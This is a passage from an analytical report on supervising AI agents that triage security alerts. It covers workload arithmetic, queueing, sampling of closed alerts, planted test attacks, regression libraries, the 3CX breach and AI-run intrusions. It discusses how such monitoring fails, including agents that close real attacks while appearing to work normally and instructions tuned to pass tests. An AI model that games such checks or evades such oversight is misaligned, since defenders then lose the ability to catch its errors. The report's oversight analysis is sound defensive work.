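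With CyberAlly, the share of alerts that were false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent. Investigations took one hour instead of three, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. The share of tickets created automatically rose from 10 to 75 per cent.

These are large improvements, but Mohsin and colleagues describe no control group that faced the same attacks without the assistant, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from differences between the exercises. They call misclassifications rare without giving a number, and do not report how many attacks the defenders missed. Analysts had to reverse some blocks that CyberAlly made by mistake. The exercise shows that a team can raise an assistant's autonomy in steps, but not whether this team did so at the right time or went too far.

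### Confidence scores and unequal costs

The unequal harm from missed attacks and false alarms also matters once a case reaches an analyst. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared their cost-based display with two others in a simulation, which used two simple classifiers on the UNSW-NB15 dataset and weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Display and rule | Logistic regression: missed attacks | False alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | False alarms |
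|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, escalate at 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected score, escalate at 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Corrected score with a recommendation, escalate at 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The last display used scores corrected to match how often alerts were attacks. Missed attacks fell by more than 90 per cent, while false alarms rose by about half. But the researchers also lowered the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.09, which would reduce missed attacks even with uncorrected scores, so their results do not show how much the correction contributed.

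The display also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a corrected score between 0.45 and 0.55, because the classifier is unsure about it. This rule never changes a decision here, since every such alert already scores far above 9 per cent.

A SOC could not copy the corrected scores directly either. The test data contained tens of thousands of attacks, and a score that is accurate on that data would greatly overstate the risk in a queue where one alert in 13,000 comes from an attack. Each SOC would need to correct the scores with its own alerts, and most have very few confirmed attacks to use. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but had not run it when they published these results.

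### Should a person make every core decision?

Some practitioners would reject a threshold because they want a person to make every important decision. Most of those interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted people to make the final check. Jalalvand and colleagues cite guidance from MITRE, a US research organisation, that automation assists skilled analysts but does not fully replace their judgement. The evidence on novel cases and those that depend on local knowledge supports this view, since an agent can get them wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

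The chief information security officers in the same interviews replied that there are too many alerts. At the NCSA, spending two minutes on each alert left after automatic blocking would have taken almost 60 people working eight-hour shifts, and the centre had nine. Mohsin and colleagues likewise write that requiring human approval for everything creates bottlenecks, while too little oversight lets errors go unnoticed.

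The two sides disagree less if a core decision means something like disabling an important account, because those decisions are few enough for a person to consider each one. They disagree mainly about closing alerts, where a mistake can be just as serious but the volume is far greater. Requiring a person to approve every closure would not guarantee much protection, because an analyst who approves hundreds of benign verdicts a day may catch even fewer than the 54 per cent caught in Bono's trial.

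People can instead decide which kinds of alert an agent may close. At the NCSA, a single exemption for the security firms hired to test its defences could have covered 2.7 million alerts. It would also have covered any attacker who took over one of those firms' machines, so someone would have to limit it, for example to the dates of the test and the systems being tested.

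## Does supervising agents reduce the workload?

Workload can mean the number of cases analysts handle, the hours those cases take or the mental effort they demand. An agent that closes most alerts greatly reduces the number of cases, but it reduces the hours by less and may not reduce the effort at all.

### Cases and hours

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a week and its analysts spend an average of 10 minutes on each, or 167 hours in total. If an agent checks them all first and passes on 18.4 per cent, as AIDA did in ALERT-BENCH, the analysts are left with 184 cases. At 30 minutes each, those take 92 hours. The analysts handle 82 per cent fewer cases but spend only 45 per cent fewer hours on them.

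The average case takes longer because the agent has removed the quick ones. If the 184 cases always took 30 minutes, the other 816 took about five and a half minutes each, so the agent saves only that much time on each case it removes. Quick cases also account for a smaller share of hours than of cases in the model SOC that Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) use in *From Hype to ROI* to estimate the costs and benefits of language models. They assume 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, based on their own experience and a review by senior practitioners. Low-severity alerts make up 61 per cent of the cases that reach their analysts but only 31 per cent of the hours.

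Both numbers in the worked example could be quite different in a real SOC. Attacks were far more common in ALERT-BENCH than in most real queues, where the share of alerts passed to analysts depends mainly on false alarms. Analysts would have 12 cases and 6 hours of work at AIDA's false-alarm rate of about 1.2 per cent, but 266 cases and 133 hours at the 26.6 per cent rate of Amazon's agent.

The 30 minutes is also a guess. The main users of the university's agent had median times of 8 to 21 minutes per ticket, but those tickets included routine ones that an agent might have closed by itself. If each of the 184 cases took 54 minutes, they would take as many hours as the original 1,000 alerts.

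Supervision adds work. Suppose analysts spend 10 hours a week tuning the agent and correcting its instructions, and also recheck 5 per cent of the closed alerts. At 10 minutes each, the rechecks would take about 7 hours. The total would rise from 92 to 109 hours, and the saving would fall to 35 per cent. A small SOC would save a smaller percentage, because tuning takes about as long for a few alerts as for many. With 200 alerts a week and the same 10 hours of tuning, the saving would be about 11 per cent.

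### Alerts that nobody used to check

These savings apply only if analysts used to check every alert, and in many SOCs they did not. In the Ponemon survey that Crogl paid for, organisations investigated 37 per cent of their alerts. At that rate, analysts at the SOC in the example would have checked 370 alerts in 62 hours. If an agent now checks all 1,000 and passes on 184, analysts need 92 hours, about 50 per cent more than before.

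Supervising agents saves the SOC hours only if its analysts used to check more than 55 per cent of alerts. Prophet Security's survey put the share at 72 per cent, which would mean a fall from 120 hours to 92. The increase calculated for a share below 55 per cent is probably too high, because analysts tend to skip low-severity alerts and an agent would escalate fewer of those.

Longer hours could still be worthwhile, since the SOC now looks at 630 alerts that it used to ignore. Some companies buy agents for this reason. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* describes a customer, the security firm ECS, that puts 30,000 alerts a month through the vendor's agent so that its existing team can handle more. This increases coverage but may not have reduced analysts' hours.

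### How much time an agent saves on each case

An agent can also speed up the cases that it passes on, by gathering evidence and drafting the report. How much this saves depends on how often the agent is right. Casoria and colleagues assume that a case takes 75 per cent of the usual time when the model's answer is correct, including the time to check it. When the answer is wrong, the analyst finishes the assisted attempt and then does the whole task again by hand, which takes 175 per cent of the usual time. For a model with accuracy *E*, the average time is

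0.75 × *E* + 1.75 × (1 − *E*) = 1.75 − *E*,

as a share of the time by hand. The saving is therefore *E* − 0.75. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time saves 17 per cent, one that is right 87 per cent of the time saves 12 per cent, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time saves nothing.

The formula leaves out wrong answers that nobody notices. Those take no extra time, so an analyst who accepts every draft appears to save the full 25 per cent. Bono's phishing trial suggests the omission is serious, since nearly half of the analysts accepted a planted verdict that a malicious email was benign.

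Casoria and colleagues find that most of the set-ups they modelled lose money when analysts check the output, once the costs of the technology and its introduction are included. Letting the model work alone improves the financial result far more than making its errors cheaper to correct. But one additional breach every seven years, at $10.22 million each, would cancel the savings from letting their most accurate model work alone. Their accuracy figures come mainly from multiple-choice tests of models, many of them obsolete, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact results.

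In a randomised trial, security analysts worked 22 to 26 per cent faster with a language model, although experts were about 26 per cent slower on one response task. The experts may have already known what to do and lost time reading the model's answer.

### The Cloud Security Alliance experiment

An experiment with Dropzone AI's agent showed a larger saving. In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry non-profit, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two alerts either with the agent or by hand. Dropzone, one of the Alliance's corporate members, commissioned the study. The Alliance did the analysis and states that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

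Both alerts represented cases that had already passed triage. One concerned public access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other failed logins to Microsoft's identity service. The Alliance counted an answer as accurate if the participant correctly decided whether the case needed further action.

| Case | Time with the agent | Time by hand | Accurate with the agent | Accurate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
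| Cloud storage | 58 minutes | 105 minutes | 97% | 68% |
| Failed logins | 30 minutes | 78 minutes | 85% | 63% |

The agent cut the time by 45 per cent on the first case and 61 per cent on the second. Accounts of the study differ on accuracy. The figures in the table come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives 86 and 81 per cent for the people who worked by hand. Those figures would reduce the accuracy gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4.

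The Alliance's figures are almost certainly correct. The official summary of the full report, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), gives the gain in accuracy as 22 to 29 per cent, and only the figures in the table produce those numbers. The Alliance calls the gains per cent, but they are percentage points. Its press release also assigns the two gains to the opposite cases.

The group that used the agent may have been small. Dropzone's percentages for users' opinions of the agent, such as 94, 88, 82 and 53 per cent, all match whole numbers out of 17, and the group's two accuracy figures match whole numbers out of 34. If only about 34 of the 148 participants used the agent, the results are less precise than a study of 148 people would normally produce. Participants may also have dropped out after being randomly assigned, which would make the groups harder to compare.

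The experiment is good evidence that an agent can save a lot of time on a long investigation when it does the work well. It covered only two cases, so it is weak evidence about the average alert, and the Alliance's summary includes no case in which the agent was wrong. The participants were using the agent for the first time, so practised users might save more. The two cases still took them 30 and 58 minutes with the agent, so the 30 minutes in the worked example may be too low for difficult cases.

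### Microsoft's studies of live operations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a Microsoft study of its customers' daily work, compared 89 organisations that had adopted the company's generative AI tool with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of 95,522 incidents. In the third month after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was 30 per cent lower among the adopters.

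The evidence for this effect is weak. The result for the third month was barely significant (p = 0.0487, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the first two months showed no significant difference. If the tool had no effect, three independent monthly tests would still produce at least one significant result about 14 per cent of the time. The tool could also have had a real effect that appeared only once analysts had learned to use it.

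The study states that it cannot show cause because of unobserved differences between the organisations. An organisation that buys a new AI tool may also be hiring analysts or improving its procedures. The study also measured how long incidents took to resolve, which includes waiting, so a shorter time does not mean that analysts did less work.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem with cause, and its results are more mixed. Adopters had 23 per cent fewer alerts per incident. They also reopened 68 per cent fewer incidents, but before the researchers filtered the data this difference was only 19 per cent and not statistically significant. Analysts with the tool classified alerts about possible leaks of confidential data 18 per cent faster when the leak was real, but no faster when the alert was a false positive. False positives are the largest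 part of the queue in most SOCs, so that part would take as long as before.

Microsoft sells the tool, and its employees wrote both studies. The tools studied are well behind the agents on sale in late 2026, so the effect today could be larger than either study found.

### Why queues grow so quickly

A SOC that saves hours can leave its analysts with some spare time or give them more to do. If it keeps them almost fully busy, cases will wait much longer for attention. For one analyst with cases arriving at random, a standard formula gives the average wait as

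handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the analyst's time spent on cases. As *u* approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. An analyst who is busy half the time usually has a gap in which to catch up after several cases arrive together. One who is busy 95 per cent of the time rarely does.

The formula assumes that handling times vary widely, as when some investigations take five minutes and others take hours. The second column shows the waits it gives for cases that take 30 minutes on average. The third column uses the equivalent formula for a team of four that shares one queue.

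| Share of time busy | Average wait, one analyst | Average wait, four analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 59 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Waits are shorter with a team than with a single analyst because someone is more likely to be free, but they still more than double when utilisation rises from 90 to 95 per cent.

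Even a team with plenty of spare time can fall behind during an attack. Four analysts who take 30 minutes per case can handle eight cases an hour. If they normally receive four, they are busy half the time. Suppose an attack then generates 60 cases in one hour. At the end of that hour, 52 are still waiting. If new cases then arrive at the usual rate, the team needs another 13 hours to clear the backlog. A case at the back of the queue waits six and a half hours, and it could contain evidence of where the attacker went next.

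An agent makes the analysts' queue more uneven because it removes the steady flow of routine alerts but passes on sudden bursts. Sixty extra alerts increase a queue of 1,000 by 6 per cent, but if the agent escalates them all, they increase a queue of 184 by a third. A SOC can avoid much of this by using software to combine alerts from the same attack into one case. The database break-in at the NCSA set off 1,101 alerts but needed only one investigation.

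A SOC should therefore base its staffing on the workload during an attack rather than the weekly average. The 45 per cent saving in the worked example does not mean that the SOC can safely cut its analysts' hours by that much.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one person can supervise with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = time a machine can be left alone / time each intervention takes + 1.

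If a robot can work for 20 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 5 minutes, one person can help four other robots in the meantime. The fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5.

AIDA, an agent that investigates alerts, took 12.7 seconds per alert and escalated 18.4 per cent, so it ran for about 69 seconds between escalations. If each escalation takes an analyst 30 minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 69 / 1,800 + 1, or about 1.04. This leads to the odd result that one person could supervise only one agent, which would be idle nearly all the time.

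In practice, the agent can put the case in a queue and start on the next alert, whereas a robot stuck in a doorway has to wait for help. Running without a break, one copy of AIDA could check about 283 alerts an hour and escalate 52 of them, enough to occupy 26 analysts. The limit is therefore how many escalated cases the analysts can handle, and adding agents does not raise it. Fan-out is more useful when the agent must stop, for example to get approval before disabling an account.

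The estimate also assumes that the person knows when a machine needs help. A supervisor can see that a robot has stopped moving, but an agent that wrongly closes an alert appears to be working normally. How long a supervisor can safely leave the agent alone depends on how often it makes such mistakes, which few SOCs know.

Switching between tasks also takes time, because an analyst who returns to a half-finished case has to remember what the evidence showed. The simple formula ignores this time unless the intervention time includes it. In The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, one of the researchers behind a survey of US workers says productivity starts to drop at around three AI tools at once. Those workers used many kinds of AI, so three is not a limit for security agents, but it is much lower than a calculation based only on working times would suggest.

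### Is the remaining work more tiring?

In the worked example, an eight-hour shift used to contain about 48 alerts, including 9 that took half an hour each. With the agent, the shift contains 16 cases, each taking half an hour. The analyst handles nearly twice as many difficult cases in the same hours, with no easy ones in between.

The Alliance argues that its experiment shows an agent makes analysts more resistant to fatigue. The Alliance scored each investigation against seven things a thorough analyst should cover. From the first case to the second, the score fell by 29 per cent for people working by hand and by 16 per cent for those with the agent.

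People working by hand had already spent 105 minutes on the first case when they began the second, compared with 58 minutes for those using an agent. They may have been more tired because they had worked longer. Analysts with an agent keep this advantage if they take a break after finishing early, but lose it if they spend the time on more cases. Although the agent shortened the work, both groups found the cases about equally difficult, according to Virtualization Review.

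The survey of US workers suggests why both claims about fatigue could be true. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,488 people studied for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI. Those who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout but no lower mental fatigue. ITPro explains that burnout measures mostly cover physical and emotional distress, while acute mental fatigue comes from demanding more attention and memory than a person has. An analyst could be less worn down by repetitive alerts and still find it harder to concentrate by the end of a shift.

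Overseeing AI was the most tiring way of using it. People whose work involved a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than those whose work involved little. The researchers also linked fatigue to a feeling that AI had increased the workload, because people had to track more results in the same time. A SOC that spends all the time it saves on alerts it used to ignore could give analysts both a lot of oversight and the feeling that their workload had grown.

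But the survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, since employers may be more likely to ask people with demanding jobs to supervise AI. It also covered workers in general, and security analysts may be more used to constant monitoring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that only 14 per cent of those using AI had ever experienced this kind of fatigue.

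A SOC could test how the agent affects its own analysts by measuring how much their accuracy falls over a shift, the third of Ndichu and colleagues' measures of alert fatigue. It would need to compare shifts with and without the agent, using cases whose answers it already knows. The manual group in the Alliance's experiment worked for about three hours, which is too short to show what happens at the end of a working day.

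Staff turnover is easier to count but harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that 34 per cent of workers with AI-related fatigue intended to leave their company, compared with 25 per cent of those without it. But SOCs were losing people long before they had agents to supervise. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure that 70 per cent of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years, and the usual explanation is the repetitive work that agents now do.

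## How can supervisors check the alerts that agents closed?

Analysts rarely reopen closed alerts, so a missed attack comes to light only if the attacker does something else that people notice. Reopening some closed alerts at random rarely finds a missed attack.

### The arithmetic of random samples

Suppose that one closed alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack. The chance that a random sample of *n* closed alerts contains at least one of these is

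1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

For a sample of 300, this is 3 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent only when *n* is about 30,000.

| Closed alerts reviewed each day | Chance that a day's sample contains a missed attack | Time needed for a 95% chance | Work per day at 10 minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | About 4 years | 3 hours |
| 300 | 3% | 100 days | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 26% | 10 days | 500 hours |

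The table assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they catch 83 per cent, as the analysts without AI did in Bono's phishing trial, they need about 36,000 reviews instead of 30,000. If they can see the agent's benign verdict and defer to it as often as analysts did in that trial, they need about 55,000.

A sample this small can't show that an agent is getting worse either. Suppose an update doubles the rate of missed attacks from one to two in 10,000 closed alerts. A SOC that reviews 300 closed alerts a day has a 53 per cent chance of finding one or two missed attacks in a month before the update, and 57 per cent after it.

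A random sample is much more likely to catch an attack that sets off many alerts. If an agent had closed all 17,839 network alerts that the NCSA received on the day of its database break-in, a random sample of 300 would have included about 19 from the attack. Random sampling can therefore reveal that an agent has failed on a large scale, but it will probably miss an attack that set off a single alert.

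### What random samples are good for

Random samples work well for finding common faults. If an agent bases 5 per cent of its closures on poor evidence, such as a search of the wrong time period, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one.

*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes daily checks of analysts' work at Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems. Analysts handled about 500 alerts a day, and reviewers checked 20 of them. The sample size came from ISO 2859-1, a standard that manufacturers use to accept or reject batches of goods. Reviewers found that analysts investigated alerts from Amazon's cloud inconsistently and that reports typed by hand contained many errors, so Expel automated both tasks. These faults were in human work, but the same checks would find similar faults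 in an agent's work.

InfoGuard, a Swiss security firm, applies the standard to analyses written by AI. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) divides errors into three classes. The most serious includes overlooked attacks, and the others cover faults such as unclear reasoning and procedural slips. The firm tolerates very few errors in the most serious class and increases its checks when quality falls. But reviewers must check more cases to confirm a lower error rate, so sampling is weakest for the most serious errors. Bortoluzzi does not report how many errors the checks have found.

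Vendors' statistics can hide this weakness. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI system for SOCs, review a random 5 per cent of alerts, giving a margin of error below 2 per cent. Two percentage points is 200 alerts in 10,000, so the agent could wrongly close 100 of those alerts and the error would still be within the margin.

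PwC says SOCs usually review a sample of about 10 per cent of their tickets, and it sells an agent that reviews all of them. This removes the sampling problem, but the agent mainly checks whether the work followed the client's procedures and industry frameworks. An analyst can follow a procedure fully and still close an alert about a real attack if the procedure omits the log that would have revealed it.

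### Planted attacks

Supervisors can plant their own attacks instead of waiting for rare real ones to appear in a sample. At the NCSA's base rate, a random sample would need about 650,000 alerts to include 50 from successful attacks. With planted attacks, a SOC can run 50 tests whenever it likes and know the right answer to each.

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a systematic way to do this, developed at Eindhoven University of Technology. The idea comes from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory where physicists inject artificial signals to test the detection system.

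The tool starts with recordings of network traffic from different stages of an attack, such as scanning, breaking in and contacting the attacker's server. It joins these into a complete attack, changes the addresses to match the SOC's network, and plays the traffic into the SOC's sensors. The sensors raise alerts as they would for a real attack, and analysts do not know when the planted attack will come or what it will be. Afterwards, the tool compares the analysts' reports with the details of the planted attack.

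The tool can inject attacks into live monitoring, but the researchers tested the method with recorded background traffic on two copies of a working university SOC. They gave 124 master's students, in 63 groups, 50 minutes to find two attacks. One was a noisy attack modelled on the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The other, on a mail server, was quiet and raised a single high-priority alert. Some groups used the default detection rules. For the rest, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules (14 per cent of the total) that reported harmless policy violations, such as the use of chat programs.

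| Attack | Groups that found it with the default rules | Groups that found it with fewer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy (Mirai) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| Quiet (mail server) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

Only the difference for the quiet attack was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that planted attacks can reveal the effect of a small change in a SOC's set-up. The detection rates are a poor guide to how professional analysts would perform, because the students had only brief training and knew that at least one attack was coming.

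The same method can test an agent, but it takes many planted attacks to show that the agent's miss rate is low. Suppose a SOC plants 50 attacks and the agent escalates all of them. If the agent's true miss rate for such attacks is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 6 per cent. The SOC can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the agent misses fewer than about 6 per cent of attacks like these. A single miss would raise that limit to about 9 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the agent would have to catch about 300 planted attacks without a miss.

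The result also applies only to attacks like the planted ones. A test that planted only web probes would have given AIDA a miss rate of 1.4 per cent, although AIDA missed 4 of the 5 ALERT-BENCH alerts about other steps. Supervisors learn much less from 50 variations of one attack than from 50 different attacks, because an agent that recognises one variation will probably recognise the rest.

Planted attacks must look real to the agent. If the SOC has told the agent to ignore alerts triggered by the firm that tests its defences, an attack from that firm's addresses tests only whether the agent follows the instruction. Someone also has to be ready to stop the agent or an analyst from disconnecting a working server in response to a planted attack.

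### Choosing which closed alerts to review

Reviewers can find more missed attacks by concentrating on the closures most likely to be wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, these included alerts that an agent closed after its searches found no records. Based on the counts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, such closures made up about 21 per cent of closures by the five simpler approaches, but 35 per cent of the missed attacks. If a SOC with the same pattern spent all 300 daily reviews on them, each review's chance of finding a missed attack would rise from 3 per cent to only about 5 per cent.

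A SOC can also review a larger share of the closures where a mistake would do the most damage. InfoGuard does this by selecting critical cases much more often than others. Reviewers may not find more missed attacks this way, but those they find will matter more. They should still check some randomly chosen low-risk cases, or the SOC might not discover that it has misjudged the risk.

Using a second agent to choose which closures to check works better than sampling at random. Of the 91 attack alerts that the Direct-Prompt approach missed, 65 were escalated by at least one of the other four approaches. Between them, those four also escalated about 14 per cent of the harmless alerts that Direct-Prompt had closed. If the SOC closed 10,000 alerts a day, they would flag about 1,400 for review. Checking 300 of those would give about a 15 per cent chance of finding a given missed attack, five times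 the chance with a random sample of 300 closures. However, the SOC would have to pay for four more investigations of every alert.

The second agent should run its own searches without seeing the first agent's verdict or reasoning. AIDA's Adversary runs no searches, so it can flag that something is missing but cannot look for it. Even separate agents will make the same mistake if neither has the right log or information about the organisation's habits.

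### Re-running old cases

A SOC has to repeat its tests whenever the agent changes, because a new model can behave very differently with the same instructions. AIDA running on Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts in a subset of ALERT-BENCH. With Gemma4 31B it missed none but raised 31 false alarms.

The SOC can keep a library of old alerts whose correct verdicts it knows, including those from confirmed and planted attacks, and run the agent on them after every change to its model, instructions or tools. It should compare the results case by case. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B had the same numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts on the subset but disagreed on two alerts. In a larger library, an update could correct ten old mistakes and introduce ten new ones without changing the totals.

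The library has to include the logs as well as the alerts. If the SIEM has since deleted the logs, the agent's searches will find nothing and the test won't measure how well the agent investigates. Some cases should also stay hidden from the people who write the agent's instructions, because they could otherwise tune the agent to pass the test. AIDA's developers avoided this by tuning it on alerts that weren't in the test.

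### Tracing a breach back to closed alerts: 3CX

After confirming a breach, a SOC can search its closed alerts for earlier signs of the attack. The 3CX compromise of March 2023 is a good example of what it might find, although people rather than agents dismissed those warnings.

3CX makes telephone software and had more than 600,000 customers. Attackers linked to North Korea broke into the systems that built its desktop app and added malicious code, which customers received in official updates. SentinelOne (2023), which sells endpoint security, saw a spike in detections of the app from 22 March, and its product blocked the installers.

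The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum about the alerts. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reports that other users described the same alerts, decided they were false positives, and created exceptions to let the app run. One wrote on 28 March, "I do not like defaulting to trust", but had applied the same exception. Minutes later, 3CX's support staff told customers to take the matter up with SentinelOne. The security firm CrowdStrike publicly reported the attack the next day.

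Accounts differ on when 3CX knew about the alerts. The company's *security incident update* begins with a report from a third party on 29 March. But its chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had responded to SentinelOne's alerts by checking the app on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his emailed statement, in which he said the app passed that check and another a few days later. The company therefore knew about the alerts before 29 March, but "took no action" is a little harsh because it did check the app.

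A clean scan was weak evidence that the app was safe, because such scans look mainly for known malicious code. SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the app did when it ran. Huntress' *3cx voip software compromise supply chain threats* adds that part of the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. An analyst who searched for suspicious connections during that week could have found none and closed the alert.

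A reviewer checking a random sample of closed alerts might well have repeated the mistake, because they would have found the same clean scan and reassuring forum posts. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that the company's researchers took almost a day to work out why the product had blocked the app. A reviewer with ten minutes per alert would have had little chance of catching the mistake.

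Once the attack was public, a SOC could search for every alert about the app that it had closed since 22 March and identify the affected machines. It also needed to find and remove any exceptions, which Fortinet says many organisations had set. An exception can do more harm than a wrong closure because it also suppresses later alerts. The SOC could then look for other warnings about suspicious behaviour that it had dismissed because a scan was clean, and add the 3CX alerts to its library of test cases.

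Tracing breaches this way reveals only attacks that someone eventually discovers. Sometimes the trace finds no closed alert, in which case the detection tools need fixing rather than the agent.

### Agreement with analysts

Vendors often describe an agent's quality by how often its verdicts match those of human analysts. In a press release, CrowdStrike (2025) reports "over 98% accuracy" for its triage agent, meaning that the agent agreed with the company's own experts more than 98 per cent of the time.

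When attacks are rare, supervisors can learn almost nothing about missed attacks from the share of alerts an agent judged correctly, because an agent that closed every alert would score more than 99 per cent. Even in ALERT-BENCH, where 18 per cent of alerts came from an attack, Direct-Prompt judged about 93 per cent of alerts correctly but missed 40 per cent of the attack alerts.

Agreement also rises when the agent and the analyst make the same mistake. An agent that dismissed the 3CX warnings would have agreed with the many people who did the same. CrowdStrike trained its agent on millions of human triage decisions, so the agent may have learned some of the analysts' mistakes. Agreement will be higher still if analysts see the agent's verdict before they decide, because they tend to accept benign verdicts.

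VentureBeat advises SOCs to automate a few simple tasks first, including phishing triage, and compare the results with human decisions for 30 days. This could work for reported emails, of which a tenth or more may be malicious, but it would work much less well for general alerts. According to VentureBeat, the average large SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and a fully staffed team can handle 22 per cent of them, so analysts would check about 66,000 in a month. At the NCSA's base rate, only about five of these alerts would come from successful attacks. An agent that caught all five could still have a miss rate as high as 45 per cent.

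A buyer should ask how many known attacks the agent was tested on, what kinds they were, who chose them and how many the agent closed.

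## What can a human control when an attack takes minutes or seconds?

Planted attacks and sampled reviews can improve an agent over weeks, but a live intrusion may leave a SOC only minutes to respond. Some attackers move faster than anyone can read an alert. In those cases, a person can control the response only by deciding beforehand what the agent may do and by checking its actions afterwards. Other attacks leave time for the agent to ask a person for approval, so a SOC needs a rule for when the agent should wait.

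### How fast attacks have become

Security companies usually measure an attack's speed by breakout time, the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine after first gaining access to a network. Until then, isolating one machine can end the attack. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal attackers took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The average was 48 minutes a year earlier and 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report (Columbus, 2026). CrowdStrike used to advise detecting an attack within one minute, investigating it within 10 and fixing it within 60. It has dropped that target because the average attacker would spread well before the 60 minutes were up.

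Columbus collected most of the other measurements below, which cover different parts of an attack. The four-minute case comes from *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026), and the ten-hour case from *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| What the company measured | Time | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the group that broke in to pass its access to another group, 2025 | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
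| First access to the start of data theft, in one intrusion | Under 4 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Complete attack by an AI agent on a decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon |
| First access to data theft, in the fastest cases | 72 minutes | Unit 42 |
| Complete intrusion run by AI agents | Under 10 hours | Unit 42 |

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that the hand-off between attack groups took more than eight hours in 2022. A SOC could use those hours to clean up what looked like a minor infection before a more dangerous group arrived. The hand-off time has since fallen to 22 seconds, but defenders have probably lost less time than that suggests, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools before handing over. AI-run attacks can also last for hours, as the ten-hour intrusion did, although Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, estimates that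 people would have needed about two weeks for the same work.

Each company sees only the incidents that reach it, and most sell products for stopping fast attacks. Human attackers can also be very fast without AI agents. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools". Rapid7, another security vendor, finds that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that AI has not greatly changed practical defence.

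AI-run attacks were nevertheless becoming more common in late 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop). Attackers were using software built for testing defences, which lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. Combined with cheap open models, it can try known weaknesses on all of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. The results ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

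Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC also considers these tools easy to detect for now, though later versions may be stealthier. Early detection is of little use if nobody acts on it. In September, an AI agent attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that the agent used two previously unknown flaws to gain full control of the institute's ticketing system within seconds. According to Columbus, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin its response and another nine hours to contain the attack.

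Detection therefore took only about 1 per cent of the total time. A company with a staffed SOC should do far better than volunteers who had to assemble in person, but it too would gain little from faster detection if people were slow to answer its containment requests.

### One attack beside one approval request

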